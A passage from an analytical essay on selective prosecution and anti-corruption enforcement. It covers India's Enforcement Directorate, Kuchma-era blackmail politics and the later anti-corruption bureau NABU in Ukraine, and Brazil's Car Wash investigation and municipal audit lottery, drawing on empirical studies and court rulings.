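Most ED cases make no progress for years, whoever the accused is. The ED won two convictions in 193 cases, so 25 politicians chosen at random from those cases would probably have had none. Tiwary looked at whether the agencies kept acting, a broader measure than convictions, but the result still needs to be compared with what happened to accused politicians who stayed in opposition. The 95 per cent figures can't be used for that comparison because they cover whom the agencies investigated, not how far they took each case.

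Some of the delays also have specific causes. The Supreme Court had halted the CBI and ED proceedings against Ashok Chavan, a Congress politician who joined the BJP in 2024, so the agencies could not have moved against him whichever party he was in. The CBI had been waiting since 2019 for permission to prosecute Suvendu Adhikari of West Bengal, who joined the BJP in 2020. His switch cannot have caused the delay, though it may have prolonged it.

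Timing could also mislead, because politicians are most likely to switch soon after a raid, when the pressure on them is greatest, and a raid is often followed by a quiet period while investigators read what they seized. *Know Your Turncoats, Part 22* (Choudhary, 2024) describes Tapas Roy of West Bengal, whom the BJP had accused of corruption. The ED raided his home in January 2024, and he joined the BJP in March. Opposition leaders soon alleged that his case had stalled, but a few quiet weeks are weak evidence of that.

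The nine-year delay in Himanta Biswa Sarma's case is harder to explain. The CBI investigated him over an investment fraud in 2014, when he was in the Congress party. He joined the BJP in 2015 and later became chief minister of Assam. By 2024, the case had made no progress.

Some cases begin when a politician leaves the ruling side, and the idea that weak cases simply stall doesn't explain that either. NewsClick gives examples from the years when Congress was in power. In 2013 the DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, quit the governing coalition, and two days later the CBI raided the house of DMK leader M.K. Stalin over imported luxury cars. The agency had known about the cars for a month. Jagan Mohan Reddy left Congress in 2010, and the CBI arrested him in May 2012. These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that the practice is older than the BJP's government.

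A stricter test would compare politicians who switched parties with those who did not, within scandals where agencies accused several politicians at once. The evidence against them would still differ somewhat, but their alleged offenses would be roughly comparable.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Poblete-Cazenave (2021), in *Crime and Punishment*, had a proper comparison group, but he studied winning office rather than changing party. Candidates for India's state assemblies must declare their pending criminal cases before each election. He collected 1,349 such cases against candidates who were not in office, won or lost by five percentage points or less, and ran again at a later election. He counted a case as closed without a conviction if it was missing from the later declaration, as 59 per cent were.

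As in Ali's study of Pakistani courts, narrow winners and narrow losers should be about equally guilty. Poblete-Cazenave estimated:

chance of closure = constant + β₁ × (won) + β₂ × (state ruling party) + β₃ × (won and state ruling party) + controls

Winning raised the chance of closure by about 17 percentage points for candidates in the state's ruling party (β₁ + β₃). It lowered the chance by about 6 points for other candidates (β₁), though this result was at best borderline significant. Ali likewise found that opposition politicians fared worse if they won. The published version of Poblete-Cazenave's study, *Do Politicians in Power Receive Special Treatment in Courts* (2023), also finds that only ruling-party winners benefit.

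With all controls included, β₁ is −0.060, β₂ is −0.159 and β₃ is 0.237. These sum to about 0.02, meaning that ruling-party winners' cases closed only about 2 points more often than those of opposition candidates who narrowly lost. Much of the 17-point gap exists because the cases of ruling-party candidates who lost closed unusually rarely. Perhaps ruling parties protect only members who hold a seat, but the low rate among losers does not fit the idea that party membership alone is enough for protection.

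Poblete-Cazenave also examined court records for 591 cases in two states. About 44 per cent of the cases against ruling-party winners ended before trial, compared with 27 per cent of those against ruling-party losers. Prosecutors, who are appointed by state governments, withdrew 40 per cent of the winners' cases that ended before trial. A judge had already found enough evidence in each case to continue, so it is hard to argue that the cases were baseless.

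The study is good evidence that politicians can escape existing cases when their party controls the prosecutors, but it doesn't test whether this happens in the ED. Most of the cases involved offences such as assault and rioting, state prosecutors handled them, and many dated from before 2014. Belonging to the prime minister's party made no detectable difference.

### The government's reply and the courts

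The finance ministry says the ED acts on credible evidence, regardless of political affiliation, and is open to judicial review. In the same answer to parliament, it said it kept no record of the accused politicians' parties and had no information on whether cases against the opposition had increased, so its own data cannot support its claim that affiliation plays no part.

The ED's director, Rahul Navin, said in 2025 that the money-laundering law had been "largely ineffective" before 2014, according to ThePrint's *98% ED cases involving politicians filed against opposition leaders*. Moneylife reports that the agency's searches rose from 46 in 2014–15 to 2,600 in 2023–24. The increased activity explains why there are more cases, but not why so few of them concern the BJP.

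Judicial review did little to restrain the ED at first. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld its powers of arrest, search and seizure, and in 2023 it refused to take up a joint petition from opposition parties. The Court has been more critical in 2026. In September it asked the ED to account for the time it takes to resolve property freezes and stressed the harm the freezes do, according to Hindustan Times' *‘3,000 cases in 180 days’* (2026). In October it warned the ED not to exceed its legal powers or interfere with other agencies, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Warns ED Against Meddling In Functioning Of Other Agencies*. In November it let an opposition leader's temporary release stand, as Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Dismisses ED's Challenge To Azam Khan's Interim Bail*.

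The Court has also sided with the ED. In January 2026 its agents searched the home of a director of I-PAC, the consultancy running the election campaign of the Trinamool Congress, which governed West Bengal. The state's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, went to the house with senior police officers during the raid. In April the Supreme Court said that such interference put democracy in peril.

### Who gained power

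The political gains are easiest to see in Maharashtra. Newsreel Asia's *23 Out of 25 Opposition Leaders Reprieved from Corruption Charges* (2024) notes that 12 of the 25 politicians were from the state and changed sides during the upheavals that brought the BJP back into its government. Some surely wanted office as much as safety, so it is unclear how many would have stayed in their parties without an investigation.

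A party loses control of the agencies when it loses national power. The CBI arrested the BJP's Amit Shah on a murder charge in 2010, under the Congress-led government. A court cleared him in December 2014, after the BJP had won the national election, and the CBI did not appeal. He later became home minister. Selective accountability in India would concentrate power for long only if it helped the ruling party keep winning elections.

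The ED's work around the West Bengal election of April 2026 may matter more than its cases against individual politicians. In the 23 days before the vote, it carried out eight searches at more than 50 premises and arrested four people, according to The Wire. It also arrested another I-PAC director. The agency described one earlier search as its "contribution towards ensuring free and fair elections". By August it had frozen the Trinamool Congress's bank accounts. Jain (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Asks ED If Trinamool Congress Can Be Allowed Funds* that the judges suggested releasing some money for the party's daily affairs. The allegations may turn out to be true, but the searches, arrests and frozen accounts hurt the party long before a court decides.

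The Supreme Court has agreed to reconsider its 2022 ruling. A new three-judge bench will re-examine the ED's powers to arrest people and seize property, as well as the strict bail rule, according to Hindustan Times' *A review of the rulebook* (2026). The hearing is due in January 2027.

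## Ukraine: secret files under Kuchma and an independent bureau since 2015

In India, outsiders have to infer that an open case keeps a politician loyal, but in Ukraine a bodyguard recorded President Leonid Kuchma ordering his subordinates to use criminal evidence for that purpose. Kuchma governed from 1994 to 2005 with the help of files on other people's crimes. After a revolution in 2014, Ukraine created an anti-corruption agency that could choose its targets without the president's consent.

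### Tolerate, record, threaten

The political scientist Keith Darden set out his theory of the "blackmail state" in a 2001 article based on these recordings. In the passage that Choy quotes, the leadership accepts and even encourages corruption among the elite, while the tax ministry, the interior ministry and the secret police, all under the president's control, keep files on it. People who obey can go on stealing, though they sometimes have to hand over a share of the proceeds. When the president needs something from them, his officials bring up the file. Mykola Riabchuk, a Ukrainian essayist who discussed the theory before the 2004 election, adds that the state applied the law very gently to loyal people and ferociously to everyone else.

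The most explicit recording is from 1999, a presidential election year. Kuchma wanted the directors of Ukraine's collective farms to support the government. He told Leonid Derkach, head of the Security Service (SBU), to send a tax official to each director with the warning that "you could find yourself in jail tomorrow". He told the interior minister, Yuriy Kravchenko, that there was "a case on virtually every collective-farm head" and that the directors had to deliver the number of votes needed.

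The bodyguard, Mykola Melnychenko, recorded about 300 hours of such conversations. An opposition leader, Oleksandr Moroz, revealed the recordings in November 2000, according to Human Rights Watch. They caused an uproar mainly because they seemed to connect Kuchma to the murder of a journalist, Georgiy Gongadze. Kuchma denied the connection.

The recordings are strong evidence of what Kuchma wanted, but they don't prove that tax officials visited the farms or that the directors gave in. There is some outside confirmation that people carried out his orders. In *The Integrity of Corrupt States*, Darden cites international election observers who reported that a television station Kuchma wanted closed did shut temporarily during the campaign. Darden also describes recordings in which Derkach and the tax chief, Mykola Azarov, told Kuchma who had taken more than their share or taken something without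 permission. Kuchma seems to have controlled how much graft officials could take, which is why Darden rejects the common view that widespread bribery means a state is falling apart.

The prosecutor general had the sole right to bring criminal charges. Darden argues in *The Trump administration wasn't rooting out corruption in Ukraine* (Good Authority, 2019) that this monopoly mattered less for prosecuting the president's rivals than for protecting corrupt loyalists from prosecution.

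### Why an unused file can be worth more than a conviction

If Kuchma had put a farm director on trial, he could no longer have used the evidence to pressure him, and a director in prison could not have delivered votes. The tax office would also have had to start a new file on the successor, who might have been honest. Without a trial, Kuchma could use the same evidence at the next election and the one after that. The director would probably keep stealing, which would add new evidence to the file. The main expense is compiling the file. This took a large surveillance apparatus under Kuchma, and AI could make it much cheaper.

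A threat also goes further than a prosecution budget, because the state rarely has to carry it out. In a hypothetical district, the prosecutor has files on 100 directors but can take only ten of them to court. Each director dislikes obeying about as much as he would dislike a year in prison, and a conviction means five years. If at least ten directors refuse, refusing makes sense for each of them only when:

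cost of obeying > (cases the prosecutor can bring ÷ directors who refuse) × sentence

A director who refuses alone is certain to face trial, and five years is worse than one, so he obeys. The other 99 reason the same way, and the prosecutor gets 100 obedient directors without a trial. But if all 100 refuse, each has a one-in-ten chance of prison, or an expected sentence of half a year, and refusing is the better choice. It becomes the better choice once more than 50 refuse. Each director's decision therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, so a system like this can appear stable for years and then collapse within weeks.

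Files on friends can also help a leader get truthful information from them. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little 2021) models a leader who relies on a secret police chief for information. If the chief wants harsher repression than the leader does, he may exaggerate threats. Without a file, he tells the truth only if the extra repression he wants is at most half the increase a false alarm would produce, because beyond that point lying brings policy closer to his wishes. If the leader can punish a suspected lie by releasing damaging material, she can trust a more biased chief.

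Soviet officials had used files in a similar way. The historian Mark Kramer told Darden that the KGB's archives in Lithuania were full of reports of illegal activity that the authorities had never acted on.

### How targets can escape

A file gives less control if the target knows something damaging about its holder. Pavlo Lazarenko, prime minister in 1996–97, fled to the United States, where prosecutors charged him with laundering money. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *When Oligarchs Go into Opposition*, his lawyers accused Kuchma of accepting expensive gifts from Lazarenko and wanted testimony about how far the corruption had spread. Lazarenko was beyond the reach of Kuchma's prosecutors and had little reason to keep quiet.

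A compromised ruler may also be more desperate to stay in power. Riabchuk argued that Kuchma could not trust any promise of immunity while the tapes existed and witnesses were alive, so handing over power was too risky for him.

Leaks are another danger. Hübert and Little give the example of Peru, where President Alberto Fujimori's secret police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept videos of politicians taking bribes. The videos leaked and Fujimori's government fell. Kuchma, by contrast, stayed in office for four years after Moroz revealed the tapes. Wilson (2001), in *Ukraine*, observed that the tapes had prompted the president's team to fight, and had also cast suspicion on the pasts of many people eager to replace him. The leak exposed Kuchma, but he still controlled the prosecutors and the tax police, so his targets had as much to fear as before.

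Voters helped some targets escape. The authorities arrested Yulia Tymoshenko, a former deputy prime minister, on corruption charges in 2001. Riabchuk writes that thousands of people voted for her in the 2002 parliamentary election just to save her from Kuchma. The authorities had to release another opposition figure, Andriy Shkil, after a district near Lviv elected him to parliament.

### The 2004 election

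Darden had expected Kuchma's system to last, because everyone able to change it benefited from it. Riabchuk disagreed. He thought escalating blackmail was turning many of the richest businessmen into secret opponents who wanted to escape it. He argued that they would dare to defect only if they expected protection from the population and from foreign governments. He predicted that the regime could fall only if its own elite betrayed it, and he feared bloodshed.

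Kuchma did not run again in 2004 and backed his prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych. *Nations in Transit* (2005), a survey of post-communist countries, describes massive fraud in the runoff on 21 November and more than two weeks of peaceful rallies against it. The Supreme Court annulled the result, and the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, won the repeat vote in December with 51.99 per cent.

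Some SBU officers had changed sides. They had been helping Yushchenko's camp since the first round, according to *Ukraine's Orange Revolution*, a 2005 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and their wiretaps provided crucial evidence of the fraud. The Jamestown Foundation's *Yanukovych-gate Unfolds After Ukrainian Elections* adds that the recordings, much clearer than Melnychenko's, reached Yushchenko within days of the runoff. The officers of the agency Kuchma had relied on to gather evidence against others could just as easily gather it against his own side.

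*Kuchma's Failed Authoritarianism* (Way, 2005) points out that most of the opposition had belonged to Kuchma's camp only a few years earlier. It treats the president's failure to control his allies as a more important cause of the regime's failure than the protests. That fits the example of the 100 directors. Because Kuchma was leaving office, his officials' threats were credible only to the extent that Yanukovych was likely to win, and every defection made his victory less likely.

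However, one election is not enough evidence to separate these causes. Way also suggests that Kuchma may have been weak because, unlike Vladimir Putin in Russia, he had no ties to the security forces. If so, blackmail may work better for a ruler who comes from the secret police than for one who only employs them.

The practice survived the revolution. Yanukovych became president in 2010, and Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian experts believed the chairman of the Supreme Court, Vasyl Onopenko, had agreed not to seek another term in return for an end to criminal charges involving his family. If they were right, dropping the charges was far more useful to Yanukovych than proving them would have been, because a loyalist then took over the court.

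New leaders also have a reason to keep old files closed. *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* (Nalepa and Sonin, 2020) models a government that could force a compromised opponent out of politics by opening the old regime's archives. The government may prefer secrecy, because an opponent whom voters suspect is easier to beat.

### Moving the choice of target away from the president

Yanukovych fled in 2014, after a second revolution. His successor, Petro Poroshenko, appointed a loyal prosecutor general, Viktor Shokin, who failed to prosecute corruption. Under foreign pressure, Poroshenko replaced him with Yuri Lutsenko, the leader of his party in parliament, who had no law degree. Darden writes that Lutsenko brought no high-level corruption cases either, and concludes that changing the prosecutor made no difference as long as the president controlled the office.

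Parliament had by then begun to build a separate system, creating the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) in October 2014 to investigate senior officials. NABU cannot indict anyone itself, so a Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) followed in 2015 to take its cases to court. SAPO is formally part of the prosecutor general's office, but the prosecutor general may not give it orders about its cases.

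A panel shortlists candidates for director of NABU, and the government must choose from the list. Under rules that parliament adopted in 2021, foreign donors propose three of the panel's six members, and a candidate needs the votes of at least two of those three. The director serves a single seven-year term, so he doesn't need to seek reappointment.

Judges then held up NABU's cases. By February 2019 the bureau had completed 48 of 180 major investigations, but courts kept postponing hearings and no one had gone to prison, according to VOA (2019). A High Anti-Corruption Court opened that September. Six foreign experts had helped vet its judges, and dozens of candidates failed because the experts doubted their integrity.

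The president kept some influence over the choice of targets. When parliament abolished its members' immunity in 2019, it let only the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, open cases against them.

### Nine days in July 2025

By the summer of 2025, NABU was investigating people close to Volodymyr Zelensky, who had won the presidency in 2019 on a promise to end this kind of politics. On 21 July the SBU and the prosecutor general's office carried out dozens of searches of NABU employees and accused some of them of links to Russia. The next day parliament passed a law that put NABU and SAPO under the prosecutor general, and Zelensky signed it that evening. He said the agencies had to be free of Russian influence.

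The law let the prosecutor general demand any NABU file, give detectives binding instructions, move cases to other agencies and close cases against top officials. Kuchma's system had depended on these powers. The law did not abolish either body or end any investigation, but it would have let an official appointed with the president's backing know what evidence existed against everyone in government and decide which of it to use.

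Ukrainians responded with the first large anti-government protests since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. At their peak, the protests drew at least 10,000 people in Kyiv. The European Union, which Ukraine hopes to join and which helps fund its government, also objected. Zelensky proposed a new bill on 24 July, and on 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence with no votes against.

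Human Rights First's *Attacking the Watchdogs* reports that some activists accuse Zelensky's office of deliberately undermining the agencies because they had investigated his circle. The timing supports this accusation, but it doesn't prove what Zelensky intended, and some of the Russian links may have been real. The selection panels and statutory guarantees offered no protection once a majority in parliament wanted to override them. NABU survived because of pressure from the public and foreign governments, the combination Riabchuk had thought defectors from Kuchma would need.

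### The Energoatom case and the conflicts of 2026

In November 2025 NABU made public an investigation of Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Detectives alleged that a group led by Timur Mindich, a former business partner of Zelensky, had taken kickbacks from the company's contractors. According to the news site ForUA, the bureau put the kickbacks at 10 to 15 per cent of each contract's value. Mindich left the country shortly before the searches. Two ministers lost their jobs, and Zelensky's powerful chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned after detectives searched his home.

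The case might well not have got this far under the July law, which would have let the prosecutor general take over the file months before the public heard of it.

RBC-Ukraine reports that NABU and SAPO completed the pre-trial investigation on 4 November 2026. The suspects include a former deputy prime minister and a former energy minister. The anti-corruption court had already convicted Energoatom's former security director in October, under a plea deal in which he promised to expose other members of the group. He also forfeited 37 million hryvnias (about $800,000) and gave more than $177,000 to two military units, according to Ukrinform. His guilty plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but his claims about the others need independent support because he had something to gain by making them.

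Other cases have involved the president's office and the security agencies. In the opinion column *Corruption is the system in Ukraine*, Aris (2026) describes the arrest of Zelensky's deputy chief of staff, Iryna Mudra, over an alleged racketeering scheme involving a dozen other senior officials. In November NABU accused a criminal group of bribing senior people in the SBU, the police and the prosecutor general's office to protect fraudulent call centres, according to NV's *NABU implicates senior SBU and police officials in alleged bribery network* (2026). If the July law had stayed in force, the prosecutor general could have taken over this case about his own office.

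The detectives reported threats with firearms during their searches, according to Denisova's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies probe possible SBU role in high-profile case* (2026). One suspect, SBU general Serhiy Duka, paid $1.4 million in bail. Within days of his release, he spent more than three hours before a parliamentary commission insisting on his innocence, Denisova writes in *Facing charges, SBU general goes all-in against anti-graft agencies investigating him* (2026).

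NABU's own staff are under investigation. *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble with a condition* (Katola, 2026) describes a report by a coalition of watchdogs that lists detectives the authorities had suspended, charged or detained, and others who had been bugged. Under Kuchma, every agency that gathered evidence answered to him. Now rival agencies hold evidence about each other, which makes it harder for anyone to control all the files but could also tempt the agencies to agree not to prosecute each other.

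### Complaints about the bureau

NABU is still slow, though less so than in 2019. Chatham House judged that Ukraine's early reforms had been much better at closing off opportunities for graft than at punishing officials who abused their posts. Katola reports that the anti-corruption court issued more verdicts in 2025 than before. Even so, the pre-trial stage of the Energoatom case ended a year after the first public accusations, and most of the suspects have yet to stand trial. Yermak and the ministers lost their posts long before any verdict. NABU's investigations can therefore punish people before trial, as those of India's Enforcement Directorate do, although Ukraine's president does not choose its targets.

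Critics on opposing sides have accused the bureau of selectivity. International Policy Digest, an opinion outlet, published the complaint that the bureau pursued mid-level officials and spared Zelensky's inner circle, and that its director, Semen Kryvonos, owed his career to Yermak. That complaint is hard to maintain after the Energoatom case, because Yermak lost his job over it.

More recently, officials under investigation have accused NABU of weakening Zelensky to force Ukraine into a bad peace deal with Russia. Sukhov explains in *A new defense for Ukraine's corruption suspects* (2026) that the agencies' Western backing has long made it easy to portray them as tools of Washington. Daria Kaleniuk, who heads the Anti-Corruption Action Center, a Kyiv watchdog, replied that suspects spread the story to distract from their own conduct. Kryvonos, who also has a stake in the dispute, believes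 that a "single center" is coordinating the attacks with support from some of the suspects, according to Denisova's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign* (2026).

The dates are evidence against the claim about the peace talks, at least in the Energoatom case. NABU began that investigation in 2024, before the current US-led negotiations. But it chose when to publish, and an agency can influence politics through timing alone.

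Foreign influence over appointments is a more serious worry. Donors' nominees can block any candidate for director, and Ukrainian voters cannot remove those nominees. A director chosen this way might hesitate to pursue a case that would embarrass a donor government. But foreign governments could also influence prosecutions when the president controlled them. In 2019 President Donald Trump asked Zelensky to open a case concerning his rival Joe Biden, and Darden saw this as an attempt to revive the old system of selective prosecution. With an independent bureau, a foreign leader who wants a particular person charged has to persuade more than the president.

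Although NABU is independent of the president, it could still use its discretion unfairly. Its detectives could spare friends or keep a file for later use. To show that they had, critics would need to look through the credible leads that NABU received but did not pursue, and find offenders comparable to those it did pursue.

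## Brazil: the Car Wash investigation and the audit lottery

If Ukraine's bureau chose its targets by lot, nobody could accuse it of sparing its friends. Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery in 2003. Operation Car Wash (*Lava Jato*), which Brazilian federal prosecutors ran from 2014 to 2021, instead followed leads from one suspect to the next, and it put a former president in prison. Both dealt largely with officials who profited from inflated public contracts.

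### Confessions, detention and one judge

Car Wash began as an inquiry into black-market money changers, one of whom worked out of a petrol station in Brasília. It led to Paulo Roberto Costa, a former director of Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. Costa and a money changer, Alberto Youssef, confessed in return for shorter sentences. They described a cartel of construction companies that shared out Petrobras contracts, overcharged for the work and passed up to 3 per cent of a contract's value to Petrobras directors and the political parties that backed them. These parties included the governing Workers' Party, to which President Dilma Rousseff and her predecessor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, belonged, and its coalition partners.

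Plea bargains drove the case from then on. A 2013 law set out how suspects could trade information for leniency. Suspects had reason to confess early, because those who waited had little new to offer. Each confession named more people. Police arrested Marcelo Odebrecht, the head of Brazil's largest construction company, in June 2015, and a court sentenced him to 19 years. After he and dozens of his executives signed plea deals, he left prison for house arrest in December 2017.

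A judge could hold suspects before trial, with no fixed limit, if he thought they might flee, destroy evidence or offend again. Defence lawyers accused the prosecutors of using detention to extract confessions. The prosecutors replied that most people who signed deals were free at the time. That weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it, because suspects who knew how long Odebrecht had spent in jail could still have confessed to avoid being detained themselves.

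Sergio Moro, a judge in the southern city of Curitiba, heard most of the early cases. Brazilian law at the time allowed one judge to authorise arrests and searches during an investigation and later decide whether the defendant was guilty. Moro also received cases connected to those he already had, so a link to Petrobras could bring a defendant from any part of the country before his court.

Moro could not try serving ministers or members of Congress; only the Supreme Court could. That court was far slower, reaching its first conviction in the operation in May 2018. By then, Moro had convicted more than a hundred people. Politicians who had left office therefore faced a much greater risk of conviction than those still in office, regardless of what prosecutors wanted.

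The bribery scheme was real. Petrobras wrote off 6.2 billion reais (more than $2 billion) for overpayments linked to bribery, and Odebrecht's company pleaded guilty in a US court, which Moro did not control. Car Wash produced 429 indictments and 159 convictions, and the Curitiba prosecutors said they had returned about 4.3 billion reais to public funds by 2021. In 2018 Petrobras agreed to pay $853 million in penalties, four-fifths of it in Brazil.

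### Lula's conviction and the 2018 election

In July 2017 Moro sentenced Lula to nine and a half years in prison for corruption and money laundering. He found that a construction company, OAS, had set aside and renovated a seaside apartment for Lula in return for help with Petrobras contracts. Lula never held legal title to the apartment. The main witness against him was an OAS executive who testified while in custody and seeking a plea deal.

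An appeals court upheld the verdict in January 2018 and raised the sentence to twelve years and one month. Lula entered prison in April. A law he had signed as president bars politicians from standing for office once a conviction is upheld on appeal, and the electoral court excluded him at the end of August, while he was leading the polls. Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing congressman, beat Lula's replacement in October, and four days after the runoff Moro agreed to become his justice minister.

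In June 2019 The Intercept Brasil began publishing Telegram messages that a source had given it. They appeared to show Moro pointing the prosecutors to a possible witness, suggesting they change the order of their operations, and advising them on how to respond in the press to Lula's defence. Moro and the lead prosecutor, Deltan Dallagnol, said that they could not confirm the messages were accurate, that criminals had obtained them by hacking, and that such contact between judges and prosecutors was normal in Brazil.

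In a 2017 message, Moro questioned an inquiry into Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a former president from a rival party, because it might offend someone "whose support is important". The allegation concerned campaign money from 1996 and was probably too old to prosecute, so Cardoso was not a comparable offender. But if the message is genuine, Moro was considering a suspect's usefulness to the operation when discussing whether to investigate him, and that usefulness should have had no bearing on the case.

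Lula left prison in November 2019, after 580 days, when the Supreme Court ruled that convicts could stay free until they had exhausted their appeals. In March 2021 a Supreme Court judge annulled his convictions because the charges were not linked closely enough to Petrobras to be tried in Curitiba, and the full court agreed in April. A panel also ruled, by three votes to two, that Moro had been biased in the apartment case. Lula's lawyers had filed the bias petition before the leak, and the majority relied mainly on things Moro had done openly, such as releasing a wiretapped call between Lula and Rousseff and publishing a witness's accusations against Lula six days before the 2018 vote.

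Neither ruling found Lula innocent. The apartment case moved to Brasília, where the time limit for prosecution had run out, so no verdict in the case stands.

### Who gained from Car Wash

Car Wash does not fit the pattern of a ruler purging rivals. Rousseff was president when the investigation began, and it badly damaged her own party before Congress removed her in 2016 over budget accounting. The owners of the meat company JBS gave prosecutors a secret recording of her successor, Michel Temer, as part of a plea deal, and he escaped trial while in office only because the Chamber of Deputies refused to allow one. Moro also sentenced Eduardo Cunha, the politician who had set Rousseff's impeachment in motion, to more than 15 years in prison.

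Bolsonaro gained the most in 2018, although he had no control over the prosecutors. Recession and general disgust with the main parties may have helped him as much as Lula's absence did. The enforcers also gained. Moro left his job as a judge to join the cabinet, and the Curitiba prosecutors arranged for half of Petrobras's Brazilian penalty, over a billion reais, to go to a private foundation they would help set up. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2019.

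Like Ukraine's bureau, the enforcers in Curitiba could have misused their independence, and they had public support, money and political careers to gain.

Most of these gains did not last. Moro resigned in April 2020, accusing Bolsonaro of interfering with the federal police. Bolsonaro's appointee as prosecutor general then disbanded the Curitiba task force. Lula regained the presidency in the 2022 election and appointed his own defence lawyer to the Supreme Court the next year. Dallagnol won a seat in Congress, but an electoral court took it away within months. Moro, however, became a senator in 2023 and will take office in January 2027 as governor of Paraná, the state whose capital is Curitiba.

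Defenders of the operation answer that two higher courts unanimously upheld Lula's conviction on the evidence, and that the Supreme Court let the Curitiba court keep his cases for years before reversing its position. They also point out that Car Wash reached businessmen, and politicians from several rival parties, whom Brazilian courts had rarely held to account. These are good arguments that the operation was more than a plot against the Workers' Party, but they are weaker as a defense of Lula's own trial, because the higher courts reviewed a record that a biased judge had assembled.

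The bias also damaged the honest part of the investigation. In 2023 Justice Dias Toffoli, whom Lula had appointed, declared the evidence from Odebrecht's settlement unusable. Many other defendants, including some who had confessed, have since relied on that ruling to get their cases thrown out.

### How the audit lottery worked

Lula's first government had started the lottery in 2003 through the new office of the comptroller general (Controladoria-Geral da União, or CGU), which audited how the selected municipalities spent federal money. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) describes the procedure. The CGU held each draw alongside the national lottery and invited the press, political parties and civic groups to watch. It drew 26 municipalities at first, and later 60 at a time, from all those with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants.

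Ten to fifteen auditors then spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts and visiting building sites. In São Francisco do Conde, in Bahia, they found that the municipality had paid 5 million reais for a road worth about 1 million. The contractor, which had no construction experience, had given the mayor's family an apartment. The comptroller sent each report to prosecutors and the local council and published a summary online.

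According to *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018), the comptroller also chose at random which projects the auditors would inspect, and an auditor who came across signs of corruption elsewhere had to ask headquarters for a new inspection order. A president could not rely on the lottery to target a particular mayor, because the average municipality had a 1.3 per cent chance of selection in any one draw, and a chance of between about 9 and 26 per cent over a mayor's four-year term, depending on the state.

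### What voters did with the reports

Because chance decided when each municipality came up, Ferraz and Finan could measure the effect of publishing the results. They studied 373 first-term mayors who could stand again in October 2004. Auditors had reported on 205 of them before the election and reached the other 168 afterwards, too late for voters to know the findings. For each mayor they counted the instances of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated invoices, and then estimated:

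chance of re-election = constant + β₁ × (report before election) + β₂ × (violations) + β₃ × (report before election × violations) + controls

In the paper's preferred regression, β₁ is 0.068 and β₃ is −0.070, so publishing a report before the election made almost no difference to the re-election chances of a mayor with one violation. It lowered those chances by about 7 percentage points for a mayor with two violations and 14 points for one with three, from a base of roughly 40 per cent. The effect depended heavily on local radio. For a mayor with three violations, publication lowered the chance of re-election by about 16 points where the municipality had one local AM station, but by only about 4 where it had none. For mayors with no violations and a local station, it raised the chance by 17 points.

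The main estimate is less solid than these figures suggest because it leaves out eleven municipalities with more than five violations. Including them reduces the effect of each violation to 3.8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant, although a version of the analysis that allows the effect to level off still shows a large penalty at three violations. Later research is also less encouraging about whether voters punish corruption. Kuipers notes in *The Effect of Informing Voters About Incumbent Malfeasance in Brazil* that people in survey experiments reliably reject corrupt candidates, while field experiments have given mixed results.

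### Less corruption the second time

By February 2015 the comptroller had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some had been audited more than once. Avis and his co-authors used these repeat audits to test whether an audit changed later behaviour. Within each draw between 2006 and 2013, they compared municipalities that had been audited before with others in the same state that were being audited for the first time.

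Previously audited municipalities had about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption. Mismanagement, such as badly kept paperwork, did not change detectably, which suggests that mayors were stealing less rather than managing better. Avis and colleagues also tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption and found no evidence of it. In places with local AM radio, corruption also fell by 7.5 per cent for each audited neighbour, so the comparison probably understates the total effect.

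An audit also raised the likelihood of a later police operation or a mayor's conviction by 20 per cent. Avis and colleagues used a statistical model of mayors' incentives to estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72 per cent of the fall in corruption, far more than fear of the voters. The 8 per cent fall itself comes fairly directly from the random draw, but the 72 per cent estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors think.

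### Where discretion came back

A lottery removes the choice of whom to audit only among those in the draw. The population limit left out 8 per cent of municipalities, but these held about 27 per cent of Brazilians and included most state capitals. The federal ministries, which answer to the same president as the comptroller, were not in the draw. The government also decided how many draws to hold, and in some years it held only one.

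Auditors still had to judge what they found. The comptroller's staff classed irregularities as mismanagement, moderate corruption or severe corruption. One case they classed as moderate involved a school that had money for lunches but served none for a year. *Políticas educacionais e o Programa de Fiscalização em Entes Federativos* (2021) examines whether the problems found in later audits of school funds came from corruption, bad management or a lack of capacity. An auditor who wanted to help a mayor could describe corruption as bad management or a lack of capacity.

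Ferraz and Finan looked for such favouritism and found none. But their test has little statistical power in the most important case, the president's party, because only about 15 of the 373 mayors belonged to it. Their estimate of the extra leniency those mayors received in pre-election reports is close to zero, but it is also consistent with a difference of one and a half violations in either direction, when the average mayor had fewer than two.

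Legal action after an audit report was even less random. Avis and colleagues found that the increase in legal action was concentrated in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district. Two equally corrupt mayors could be selected in the same lottery and face quite different risks of punishment, depending on where the nearest judge was based.

*Who Is Punishing Corrupt Politicians* (Brollo 2010) gives the clearest sign of political selection. It tracks federal infrastructure money after the audits. Municipalities with more than two violations lost about 26 per cent of this money, generally for at least three years, but the cut did not last for mayors from the president's party. Honest mayors received extra money only if they belonged to that party. Under the rules, a municipality in breach of its agreements could not receive such funds until auditors cleared it, so the government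 could favour an ally just by speeding up the process.

Brollo's finding may rest on few cases. If mayors from the president's party were as rare in her sample of 779 audited municipalities as in Ferraz and Finan's, only about ten of them would have had more than two violations. Still, the finding shows how a government can punish selectively without interfering with the audit lottery.

### The price of ignoring leads

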